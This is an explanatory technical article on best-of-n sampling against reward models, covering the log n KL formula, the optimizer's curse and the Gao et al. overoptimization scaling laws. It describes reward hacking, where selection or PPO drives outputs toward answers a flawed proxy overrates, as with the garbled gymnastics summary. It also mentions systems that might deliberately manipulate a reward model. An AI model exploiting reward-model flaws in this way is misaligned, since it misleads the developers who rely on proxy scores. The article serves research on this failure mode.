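# The number of samples in best-of-n sampling as an optimization budget against a reward model

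## Reward models, best-of-n sampling and KL divergence

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model writes n independent answers to the same prompt, a second model, called a reward model, scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. With n = 1, this is ordinary use of the model. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), related techniques often run in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on a single query.

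The reward model's score is only an estimate of quality. With a larger n, the samples include more answers that are actually good, but also more that the reward model overrates. The number of samples therefore works like an optimization budget. Increasing it raises the score of the selected answer, but past some point the answer's quality can fall. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking.

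### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Most people can say which of two replies they prefer, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good summary or a helpful reply. Developers collect many such judgments and fit a reward model to them. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

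The reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. To connect these numbers to human choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

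P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the human's choice. If the preferred answer leads by one point, the loss is 0.31, and if it trails by one point, the loss is 1.31. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) set it so that human-written summaries scored zero on average.

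### Proxy reward, true reward and gold reward

The reward model's score is the proxy reward, and the true reward is the quality one actually cares about. Stiennon and colleagues say the two differ because a reward model has limited capacity and is trained on a small number of comparisons from a fairly narrow range of answers. The labels are also noisy. Researchers on their project agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. The InstructGPT reward models predicted 72% of the choices of labelers whose data they were trained on and 70% of the choices of other labelers.

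Random errors of this kind partly average out, but systematic errors do not, and a search for high scores can exploit them. The summarization project found one such error, a bias toward longer summaries. Labelers made small edits that improved summaries. When one of these edits also shortened the summary, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

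Studying the gap between proxy and true reward would normally take fresh human judgments at every level of optimization, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a gold reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model whose scores count as the truth in the experiment. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They could then score any answer with both models without collecting more human judgments. They point out that the set-up leaves out one source of error, which is that the labels may not match what people want.

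### Two ways to optimize against the score

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference model, which is the model before any optimization against the reward, and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. The model's weights stay the same, but the distribution of answers that reach the user changes. A user who sees only the selected answers is in effect talking to a different model, or "policy" in the language of reinforcement learning. The method requires generating n answers for every prompt.

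Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. In the usual version, the model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. PPO limits the size of each update to keep training stable. Most of the computation happens once, during training. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train a model with 6.7 billion parameters. After training, the model needs to generate only one answer per prompt.

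Many small updates can carry a model a long way from where it began. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty from the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π is the policy being trained and π_ref is the reference model. The fraction is the density ratio, which is how many times more likely the answer is under π than under π_ref. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. In the summarization project, the penalty kept the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and kept its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

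In the same project, the researchers optimized one policy too far against an early reward model and printed some of its summaries. A 28-year-old man in San Jose had written on Reddit that he wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended in a plea for help with a profane description of his "policy". The policy summarized other posts, about a broken fridge or an unpaid share of rent, in nearly the same words. Readers would not choose these summaries, though they still conveyed the rough gist of each post.

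### KL divergence

Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm in the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The sum runs over all possible answers. KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

A case with two outcomes shows the arithmetic. Suppose the reference model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and the reward model always scores "yes" higher. Best-of-2 returns "no" only if both draws are "no", which happens a quarter of the time. The new distribution is 75% "yes" and 25% "no", so

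KL = 0.75 × log(0.75 / 0.5) + 0.25 × log(0.25 / 0.5) = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats.

With n = 4, the chance of "no" falls to one in sixteen and the KL divergence rises to 0.459 nats. The divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.693 nats, which is its value for a policy that always answers "yes".

Researchers use KL divergence to measure how much optimization a model has undergone because it applies to any method. The number of samples in best-of-n can't be compared directly with the number of training steps in PPO, but both methods shift the distribution of answers, and KL divergence measures that shift. For best-of-n, a simple formula gives the KL divergence from n alone, and the result is roughly the logarithm of n. Gao and colleagues describe KL divergence as a "resource to be spent".

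KL divergence is a crude measure of optimization because it counts every change in the distribution, including changes that have nothing to do with the reward. A model that switched from British to American spelling would increase its KL divergence from the original model and might gain no reward. A small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal while adding little KL divergence.

### The tilted distribution

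With the penalty included, training aims at the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over the policy's answers. Without the second term, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this collapse would occur even if the reward model were perfect, because expected reward alone gives no credit for variety.

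With the penalty, the optimum has an exact form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z

This is the tilted distribution. It multiplies the reference probability of every answer by the exponential of its reward, and the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result turns the objective into β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, so the objective is largest when the KL divergence from π* is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

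In the yes-or-no case, if "yes" has a reward of 1 and "no" has a reward of 0, the tilted distribution gives "yes" a probability of 73% at β = 1 and 88% at β = 0.5. At β = 10, the penalty dominates and the probability is 52%. Some papers write the inverse temperature λ in place of 1/β, so a larger λ means stronger optimization.

No policy with the same KL divergence as the tilted distribution π* gets a higher average proxy reward, since any policy that did would beat π* on the objective. That makes π* a natural benchmark for best-of-n. It is hard to sample from directly because, as Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) note in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, the exact calculation requires a sum over every possible continuation of a text, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Best-of-n needs only samples and their scores. It also uses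 less information than tilting, because it depends on the order of the scores but not on the distances between them. The benchmark is optimal only for the proxy, so tilting toward a flawed reward can lower the true one.

### Why selection favors overestimated answers

Decision analysts knew about the underlying problem well before language models. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a person who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their example, quoted in the reference article *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates overstates the option's value by 0.85 on average.

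The effect grows with the number of options. The highest of 10 such errors averages 1.54, the highest of 100 averages 2.51 and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.24. When the options also differ in true value, part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the split for normally distributed values and errors: the winner's score overstates its true value by

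(1 − h²) σ κₙ

on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects true differences, and κₙ is the average maximum just listed (1.54 for n = 10, and so on). If half the variance is real, half of the apparent gain is real too, at every n.

Under these assumptions, the disappointment grows but the true reward never falls. Gao and colleagues draw the same conclusion from a similar model. Since the gold reward in their experiments did eventually fall, they infer that something besides well-behaved noise contributed. They mainly suspect that optimization leads to unusual answers, where the patterns the reward model has learned no longer hold. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data but stop being better beyond some length that the data never reached.

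Accuracy on ordinary answers offers limited protection against this. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model predicts past outcomes with an arbitrarily small average error, yet the option it ranks highest is worth nothing. Best-of-n depends on the top end of the scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats the method as a contest between the highest-scoring correct and incorrect answers. If the scores of incorrect answers spread widely enough, incorrect answers can be selected more often as n grows, even when they score lower on average.

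Suppose a reference model gives one of four answers to a factual question, and both rewards use the same ten-point scale.

| Answer | Probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and wrong | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but vague | 30% | 5 | 5 |
| Correct and clear | 25% | 7 | 8 |
| Long, confident and wrong | 5% | 9 | 1 |

The reward model seriously overrates only one answer, which appears in 5% of draws. Because that answer gets the highest score, best-of-n returns it whenever it is among the n samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

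| n | Chance of returning the overrated answer | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.50 | 4.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 5.74 | 5.37 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 19% | 6.81 | 5.90 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 34% | 7.56 | 5.47 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 56% | 8.11 | 4.07 | 1.58 |
| 64 | 96% | 8.92 | 1.26 | 2.78 |

At first the extra samples mostly replace bad answers with good ones, and true reward is highest at n = 4. After that the good answers are easy to find, and further sampling mainly raises the chance of drawing the overrated one. By n = 64 the user almost always gets that answer, which is the worst of the four, even though the proxy reward has risen at every step.

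A developer normally sees only the proxy reward, which doesn't show when to stop increasing n. This raises three questions: how much KL divergence a given n actually produces, which n gives the highest true reward, and whether best-of-n and reinforcement learning overoptimize to the same degree at the same KL divergence.

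## 2020–2021: The log n formula and the first use of n as a budget

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues gave a formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the reference model:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" gave the log n formula without proof, in a footnote to an appendix. The result depends only on n, not on the prompt, the length of the answer or the quality of the reward model. A short argument about percentiles explains why. It also shows how often the selected answer beats an ordinary one and how much more likely selection can make any single answer.

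### Answers as points on a line

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, sort all possible answers to a prompt from lowest to highest proxy reward and lay them along a line from 0 to 1, giving each answer a length equal to its probability. Drawing an answer from the reference model is then the same as picking a random point u on this line, and u is the answer's proxy percentile. An answer at 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of what the reference model writes.

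Best-of-n picks n points and keeps the one farthest to the right. That point lies at or below u only if all n points do, which happens with probability uⁿ because the draws are independent. Differentiating gives the density of the selected percentile:

n uⁿ⁻¹

The reference model's density is 1 everywhere on the line, so this expression is also the density ratio. For n = 4 it is 4u³. The top answer becomes four times as likely, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as likely, and the median answer becomes half as likely. For n = 64, only the top 6.4% of answers become more likely, and the rest become less likely.

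### From the density to the formula

KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio, taken over the selected answers:

KL = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du

The logarithm splits into log n + (n − 1) log u. The first part is a constant, so it contributes log n. The second part requires the average of log u for the selected point, which integration by parts supplies:

∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log u du = [uⁿ log u]₀¹ − ∫₀¹ uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0 − 1/n

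Multiplying −1/n by (n − 1) and adding log n gives the formula. For n = 2, the result is 0.693 − 0.5 = 0.193 nats.

OpenAI's 2022 blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law*, by Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao, roughly explains where log n comes from. Best-of-n is roughly like drawing from the top 1/n of the distribution. A method that drew only from the top 1/n would make every answer there n times as likely, and its KL divergence would be exactly log n. With best-of-n, for large n, the best sample falls in the top 1/n only about 63% of the time, and the KL divergence is about one nat lower.

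### The assumption behind the formula

The integral treats each answer as a single point on the line. This works when no answer is likely enough to turn up twice among the n draws. If one answer takes up a wide stretch of the line, several points can land on it, and the user gets the same answer whichever of them is farthest to the right. The formula still counts these points as different outcomes, so it overstates the KL divergence.

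In the yes-or-no example from the previous section, where the two answers are equally likely, best-of-2 has a KL divergence of 0.131 nats, while the formula gives 0.193. At n = 64, the true value is just under 0.693 nats, while the formula gives 3.17.

Hilton and Gao state in passing the condition that the distribution must have "no point masses", meaning that no single outcome has a positive probability. A language model never satisfies this, because every text it can write has a positive probability. Long free-form answers usually come close, since the model can word them in so many ways, but one-word answers may not. Beirami and colleagues later proved that the true KL divergence can be lower than the formula's value but never higher.

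### The price of a nat

The table gives the formula's value for several n, along with the win rate against the reference model as judged by the proxy reward.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 99.998% |

When n is large, the KL divergence is close to log n − 1, so each additional nat requires about e (2.7) times as many samples. Going from 5 to 6 nats takes roughly 700 extra samples per prompt, and going from 10 to 11 takes about 100,000. Hilton and Gao conclude that best-of-n is suitable only for a small amount of optimization. In their experience with tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true reward began to fall. Matching that with best-of-n would take about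 60,000 samples per prompt.

The KL divergence grows slowly with n partly because it averages logarithms, which gives modest weight to very large density ratios. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, works out several other measures for best-of-n. One is the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared distance of the density ratio from 1 over the reference model's answers. Under the same no-repeats assumption, it equals (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2, which is about 31 at n = 64 and 499 at n = 1,000. Doubling a large n therefore roughly doubles the chi-squared divergence from the reference model but adds only about 0.69 nats to the KL divergence.

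These numbers don't depend on how good the reward model is. Best-of-64 would have a KL divergence of 3.17 nats even if the reward model ranked answers alphabetically.

### Win rate and the limit on the density ratio

The win rates in the table come from a simple argument that Beirami and colleagues give. Draw n + 1 answers from the reference model, assign n of them to best-of-n and keep the last one as its opponent. Without ties, each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to have the highest score. Best-of-n loses only when the opponent has it, so its win rate is

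n / (n + 1)

Most of the gain comes early. Increasing n from 1 to 4 raises the win rate from 50% to 80%, while going from 64 to 256 adds about one percentage point. A win here means a higher score from the reward model, so a win rate of 98.5% at n = 64 does not mean people would prefer the selected answer 98.5% of the time.

Selection can make no answer more than n times as likely as it was under the reference model, because u is at most 1 and the density ratio n uⁿ⁻¹ is therefore at most n. This bound holds even when the same answer can be drawn more than once. For that case, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, write the exact density ratio as a sum of n terms, each a product of probabilities and therefore at most 1.

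This limit holds however badly the reward model overrates an answer. If the reference model makes a certain kind of mistake in one of every 1,000 answers, best-of-100 makes it at most 10% of the time. In the four-answer example from the previous section, the overrated answer had a probability of 5%, and best-of-4 returned it 19% of the time, just under the limit of 20%.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, apply the same limit to ranking errors. They measure how often the reward model puts two of the reference model's answers in the wrong order. If best-of-n selects one of the two answers, this error rate can grow at most n-fold. The limit is useful when errors are very rare, but the InstructGPT reward models disagreed with labelers on more than a quarter of comparisons. Even if reward model errors caused only part of that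 disagreement, the limit soon passes 100% as n grows and no longer rules anything out.

### How the formula spread

Hilton and Gao's post presented the formula to a wider audience, and Hilton wrote out the derivation in a separate note. Other researchers began to use the formula as the standard conversion from n to KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues list six works from 2020 to 2024 that treat it as an equality, including the overoptimization experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Researchers have tended to be more careful recently. For example, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) cites the formula as an upper bound.

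The formula was attractive because the KL divergence is otherwise hard to calculate for best-of-n. Calculating it from the definition requires the probability of each selected answer under the best-of-n policy, which no model outputs directly.

### Increasing n against a summarization reward model

Stiennon and colleagues first used best-of-n as a source of training data. They applied it to a model with only supervised training, which gave them "effectively a mildly optimized policy requiring no training". Their values of n ran from 8 to 512, or 1.2 to 5.2 nats by the formula. Labelers compared the selected summaries with those of other models. Later reward models were trained partly on these comparisons, and therefore on some of the summaries that selection favors.

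The researchers also used best-of-n to test the scores themselves. If a score tracks quality, increasing n should yield summaries that people like better. Since best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, two scores on different scales can be compared at the same n.

They drew summaries from the supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters and raised n as high as 2,048, which is 6.6 nats by the formula. They selected summaries by four scores. Two came from their main reward models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and a third came from an earlier version of the smaller model, trained on about 75% as much data. The fourth was ROUGE, a long-established metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person.

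Human preference for the summaries selected by ROUGE peaked with fewer samples, and at a substantially lower level, than preference for those selected by any of the three reward models. The same number of samples, with the same KL divergence, could thus be too many for one score and still useful for another.

Agreement rates from the same project help explain the difference. On pairs of ordinary summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model, ROUGE agreed with an individual labeler 58% of the time, the smaller reward model 66% and the larger one 71%. On summaries from a model already optimized with reinforcement learning, ROUGE fell to 50%, which is chance level, and the reward models fell to 57% and 62%. The optimized summaries were also harder for people to rank, with agreement between labelers falling from 69% to 60%. These summaries came from a larger model, so optimization may not account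 for the whole drop.

Stiennon and colleagues also compared best-of-n with PPO. When the two methods reached the same average proxy reward, labelers rated their summaries about equally, but the PPO model had moved farther from the supervised model in KL divergence. This was an early sign that a nat of KL divergence might not add the same amount of reward under both methods.

PPO could also move much farther from the supervised model than best-of-n could. The project's final models were 14 and 18 nats away from the supervised models they started from. By the formula, best-of-n would need about 3.3 million samples per prompt to reach 14 nats. In a separate test, the researchers trained a series of PPO models against an earlier reward model, each with a weaker KL penalty than the last. As the penalty weakened, labelers' preference for the summaries rose and then fell, and eventually the reward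 model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgment. The garbled summary about gymnastics came from a model in this series with a KL divergence of about 250 nats, which best-of-n would need around 10¹⁰⁹ samples to reach.

By 2021, OpenAI's WebGPT project was using best-of-n with up to 64 samples to answer questions. This corresponds to 3.2 nats, well within the range the summarization experiment had covered, though the task and reward model were different.

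## 2022–2023: Measuring how true quality rises and falls with n

The summarization experiments of 2020 had shown that true quality rises and then falls under optimization, but not the exact shape of the curve. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured the curve with their gold reward model. They found an equation with two coefficients that relates the average gold reward of best-of-n to n. Once the coefficients are known, the equation also gives the n at which gold reward peaks.

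### The experiment

The researchers used the InstructGPT setting, in which the prompts are written instructions for many kinds of task. All models came from the GPT-3 family. The reference model had 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments and had already gone through supervised training on human demonstrations. In each of the gold model's 100,000 comparisons, the answer with the higher gold score counted as preferred. The researchers held back 10% of the comparisons for testing and trained the proxies on the rest. They left out two smaller proxies that did barely better than chance.

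They then optimized against each proxy with best-of-n and with PPO. The main PPO runs had no KL penalty. They shifted all scores so that the reference model's average was zero, and the gold scores had a standard deviation of one.

On a single prompt, the gold reward changes erratically as n grows. Gao and colleagues show the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

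| n | Selected answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A remark about a pipe that won't stay full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | A claim that things full of holes are for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
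| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-10 returned the right answer, and every larger n in the table returned a wrong one. The gold reward model also made a mistake when it scored "pothole" above "sponge." A smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

### The two fitted laws

The equations use the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL. For small changes, KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so its square root is the more natural measure of how far a policy has moved. For best-of-n, the average gold reward follows

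R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. In both laws, α sets the size of the early gains and β sets how quickly they erode. The best-of-n law is easier to read when written out in terms of KL divergence:

R = α√KL − β KL

The gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence, while the loss grows in proportion to it, so the loss eventually exceeds the gain.

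Gao and colleagues chose both laws by trying several forms and keeping those that fitted and extrapolated best, rather than deriving them from theory. The reinforcement learning law can't be right very close to the reference model, where its slope becomes infinite. The researchers tried two kinds of formula without this defect, but one extrapolated worse and the other needed a third coefficient.

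A later theoretical result supports the square root in the first term. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that gold rewards are normally distributed under the reference model, with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality between KL divergence and averages then limits the gain of any policy with KL divergence K to

K/t + tσ²/2

for every positive t. The limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). No method can therefore gain more than 1.41 standard deviations per unit of d, even with a perfect reward model. An imperfect one reduces the gain further.

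Gao and colleagues also tested the best-of-n law on new data. They had chosen its form after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they extended best-of-n to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, the curve fitted to the earlier data predicted the new gold rewards well. This is stronger evidence for the law than a close match to the data used to fit it. However, the 60-fold increase in n raised d, the law's variable, only from 2.4 to 3.2.

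The proxy reward was harder to model. It looks roughly linear in d but bends slightly, and a linear fit did not predict it well.

The exact form of the reinforcement learning law is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tests it on methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The law fit the policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, had a similar error.

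### Where the best-of-n curve peaks

The slope of the best-of-n law is α − 2βd. It is zero at the peak, so

d = α/2β, KL = α²/4β², and R = α²/4β.

A figure caption in the original paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but this is the peak's location, not its height. Past the peak, the gold reward returns to the reference model's level at d = α/β, which is twice the peak's distance and four times its KL divergence.

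Suppose, for example, that α = 1 and β = 0.2. The peak is then at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which is an n of about 1,400 by the log n formula. If a better reward model halved β to 0.1, the peak would move to d = 5, or 25 nats, and best-of-n would need about 200 billion samples per prompt to reach it.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward, β = 0.2 | Gold reward, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
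| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.15 | 1.46 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 1.25 | 1.87 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 1.16 | 2.16 |

With β = 0.1, the gold reward keeps rising through the last row of the table. An experiment that stopped at 60,000 samples would show no overoptimization, even though the law predicts it at larger n. For some reward models, the gold reward may never fall. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* sorts the behavior of best-of-n as n becomes large into four phases, including steady improvement and reward hacking.

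With β = 0.2, the curve is very flat around its peak, and any n from 64 to 60,000 gives at least 91% of the maximum gold reward. This is because a large change in n changes d only a little, and a d that is x away from the peak lowers the gold reward by βx². The peak n is also hard to estimate precisely. If the true β were 0.18 instead of 0.2, the peak n would be about 6,100 instead of 1,400. A developer who made this error would miss the peak n by a factor of about four but lose almost no quality.

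Drawing too many samples would then mostly waste compute. But this applies to the average over prompts, and the riddle shows that the quality of a single answer can change a lot over the same range.

### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

Larger proxies led to higher gold rewards. Gao and colleagues held the policy and data fixed and found that both best-of-n coefficients, α and β, changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. As the proxy grew, β fell. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every proxy size and only β changed. These trends let researchers predict the peak gold reward for a proxy of a given size.

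The researchers attribute the gap between α and the steeper slope of the proxy reward to ordinary noise in the scores, and most of β to answers unlike those in the training data. On this reading, larger proxies have a lower β because they are more robust on such answers. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper doubted that the two effects separate so cleanly. One of the researchers replied that at least part of the noise effect can be separated, but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

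Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A proxy that gives every answer a 50% chance of winning has a loss of 0.693. Averaged across sizes, training on 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.686, and four passes over the same 2,000 lowered it to 0.684. A single pass over 8,000 comparisons, which takes the same number of training steps as those four passes, lowered it to 0.655, so the proxies needed more data rather than more training steps. Larger proxies did not need much less data to pass the 2,000-comparison threshold, though Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicts some of their other internal results.

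Above the threshold, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients did not follow a clean trend. Aouad and colleagues later looked for a clean trend with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. This peak rose very slowly, in line with √log M, which increases by only 25% when M goes from 3,000 to 300,000.

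For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, log M explained 99.0%, and M explained 57%. These results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M but barely distinguish √log M from log M. Statistical tests on the two larger proxies did favor √log M. In the theory behind the formula, the total gain grows with the square root of either the KL divergence K or log M, whichever is smaller, so there is little point in increasing K much beyond what the comparison data can support.

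Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimization, whatever mix of model size and data had produced that loss. This would simplify the choice of a reward model. They describe the gold rewards at n = 1,000 as weak evidence for the hypothesis.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied language models that compare two stories and write a verdict. Models that reasoned before giving the verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than models that answered directly. But story-writing policies trained against the direct-answer models reached higher peak quality, as judged by a larger gold model, in seven of eight matched settings. The policies were optimized with a form of preference training rather than best-of-n, and the two kinds of reward model had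 also learned their task differently. The result still shows that accuracy on a fixed set of answers need not predict how well a reward model works once a policy is optimized against it.

Policy size mattered less. Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 6-billion-parameter policy, which began with better answers and gained less from optimization. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, so the peak n in best-of-n barely changed. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. They had expected a more capable policy to overoptimize sooner. They tested only these two sizes, so a trend could still appear over a wider range.

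### Best-of-n and PPO compared

PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. PPO also accumulates KL divergence step by step, because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, whereas best-of-n always selects from the reference model's own answers. Without a KL penalty, PPO's KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

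The curves for best-of-n and PPO look much more alike when plotted against proxy reward. At a given proxy reward, the two methods reached fairly similar gold rewards. Early on, PPO needed a larger increase in proxy reward to match best-of-n in gold reward, but it later reached a higher peak gold reward.

KL divergence works well for measuring optimization within a single method, where trends are smooth and peaks are consistent, but Gao and colleagues conclude that it should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. For example, if gold reward falls at 6 nats with best-of-n, that is not a reason to stop a PPO run at 6 nats.

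More surprisingly, varying the strength of the KL penalty made no measurable difference to the gold reward at a given KL divergence. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller KL divergence, much as stopping an unpenalized run early would. It also raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards, so the researchers turned the penalty off for their other experiments.

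The researchers are less confident in this finding than in the rest of the paper. In the online discussion, they said that other training settings had produced different behavior, although the result recurred in other environments. PPO's built-in limit on the size of each update also slows the growth of KL divergence. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and they did not know why.

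Developers can also collect new human labels during reinforcement learning and retrain the reward model on them. The fitted law gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If the coefficients stay the same and distances add up across rounds, splitting a run of total distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold reward. The formula must fail when k is large enough, because this term grows without limit.

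### Limits of the gold reward model

The gold reward model makes overoptimization measurable but probably understates it. The proxy and the gold model come from the same family, so they may share mistakes. When both overrate the same answer, the gold score doesn't reveal the error. The published 2023 version of the paper says that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The 3-billion-parameter proxy could therefore appear robust partly because it is similar to the 6-billion-parameter gold model.

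In a summary for the online discussion, the researchers suggest that most of the difficulty of specifying a good objective may come from the mismatch between labels and what people want, which their set-up leaves out. Nearly all their experiments used one set of prompts, though the curves looked similar in the WebGPT setting. They mostly used default settings for PPO, and other settings might produce different trends. They also advise against extrapolating the laws to systems that could deliberately manipulate a reward model, because none of the models they tested could do this.

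### Replication with open models and noisy labels

OpenAI had not released the models behind these results, so Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the experiment with public models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their gold reward model had 7 billion, and their proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. They trained the proxies on answers to 46,000 prompts, and the proxies predicted between 60% and 75% of held-out comparisons correctly.

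Coste and colleagues ran one version of the experiment with the original labels and another with 25% of the labels reversed to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

The researchers ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, or about 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs. With noisy labels, the gold reward rose and fell as in the earlier experiment, and larger proxies and more data helped in a similar way. With clean labels, they found overoptimization difficult to observe within this range. Under the best-of-n law, one possible explanation is that noise raised β or lowered α enough to bring the peak within the range tested.

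The replication gave another reason to doubt that held-out loss predicts robustness. Coste and colleagues trained several 44-million-parameter proxies on the same data, changing only the random seed. The proxy with the highest loss was not overoptimized, while some with lower losses were.

### Ensembles of reward models

Combining proxies trained on the same data might cancel some of their errors if they fail in different ways. Coste and colleagues tested this with ensembles of five proxies. All five started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same comparisons, but each had a different random initialization of its output layer and a different order of training data.

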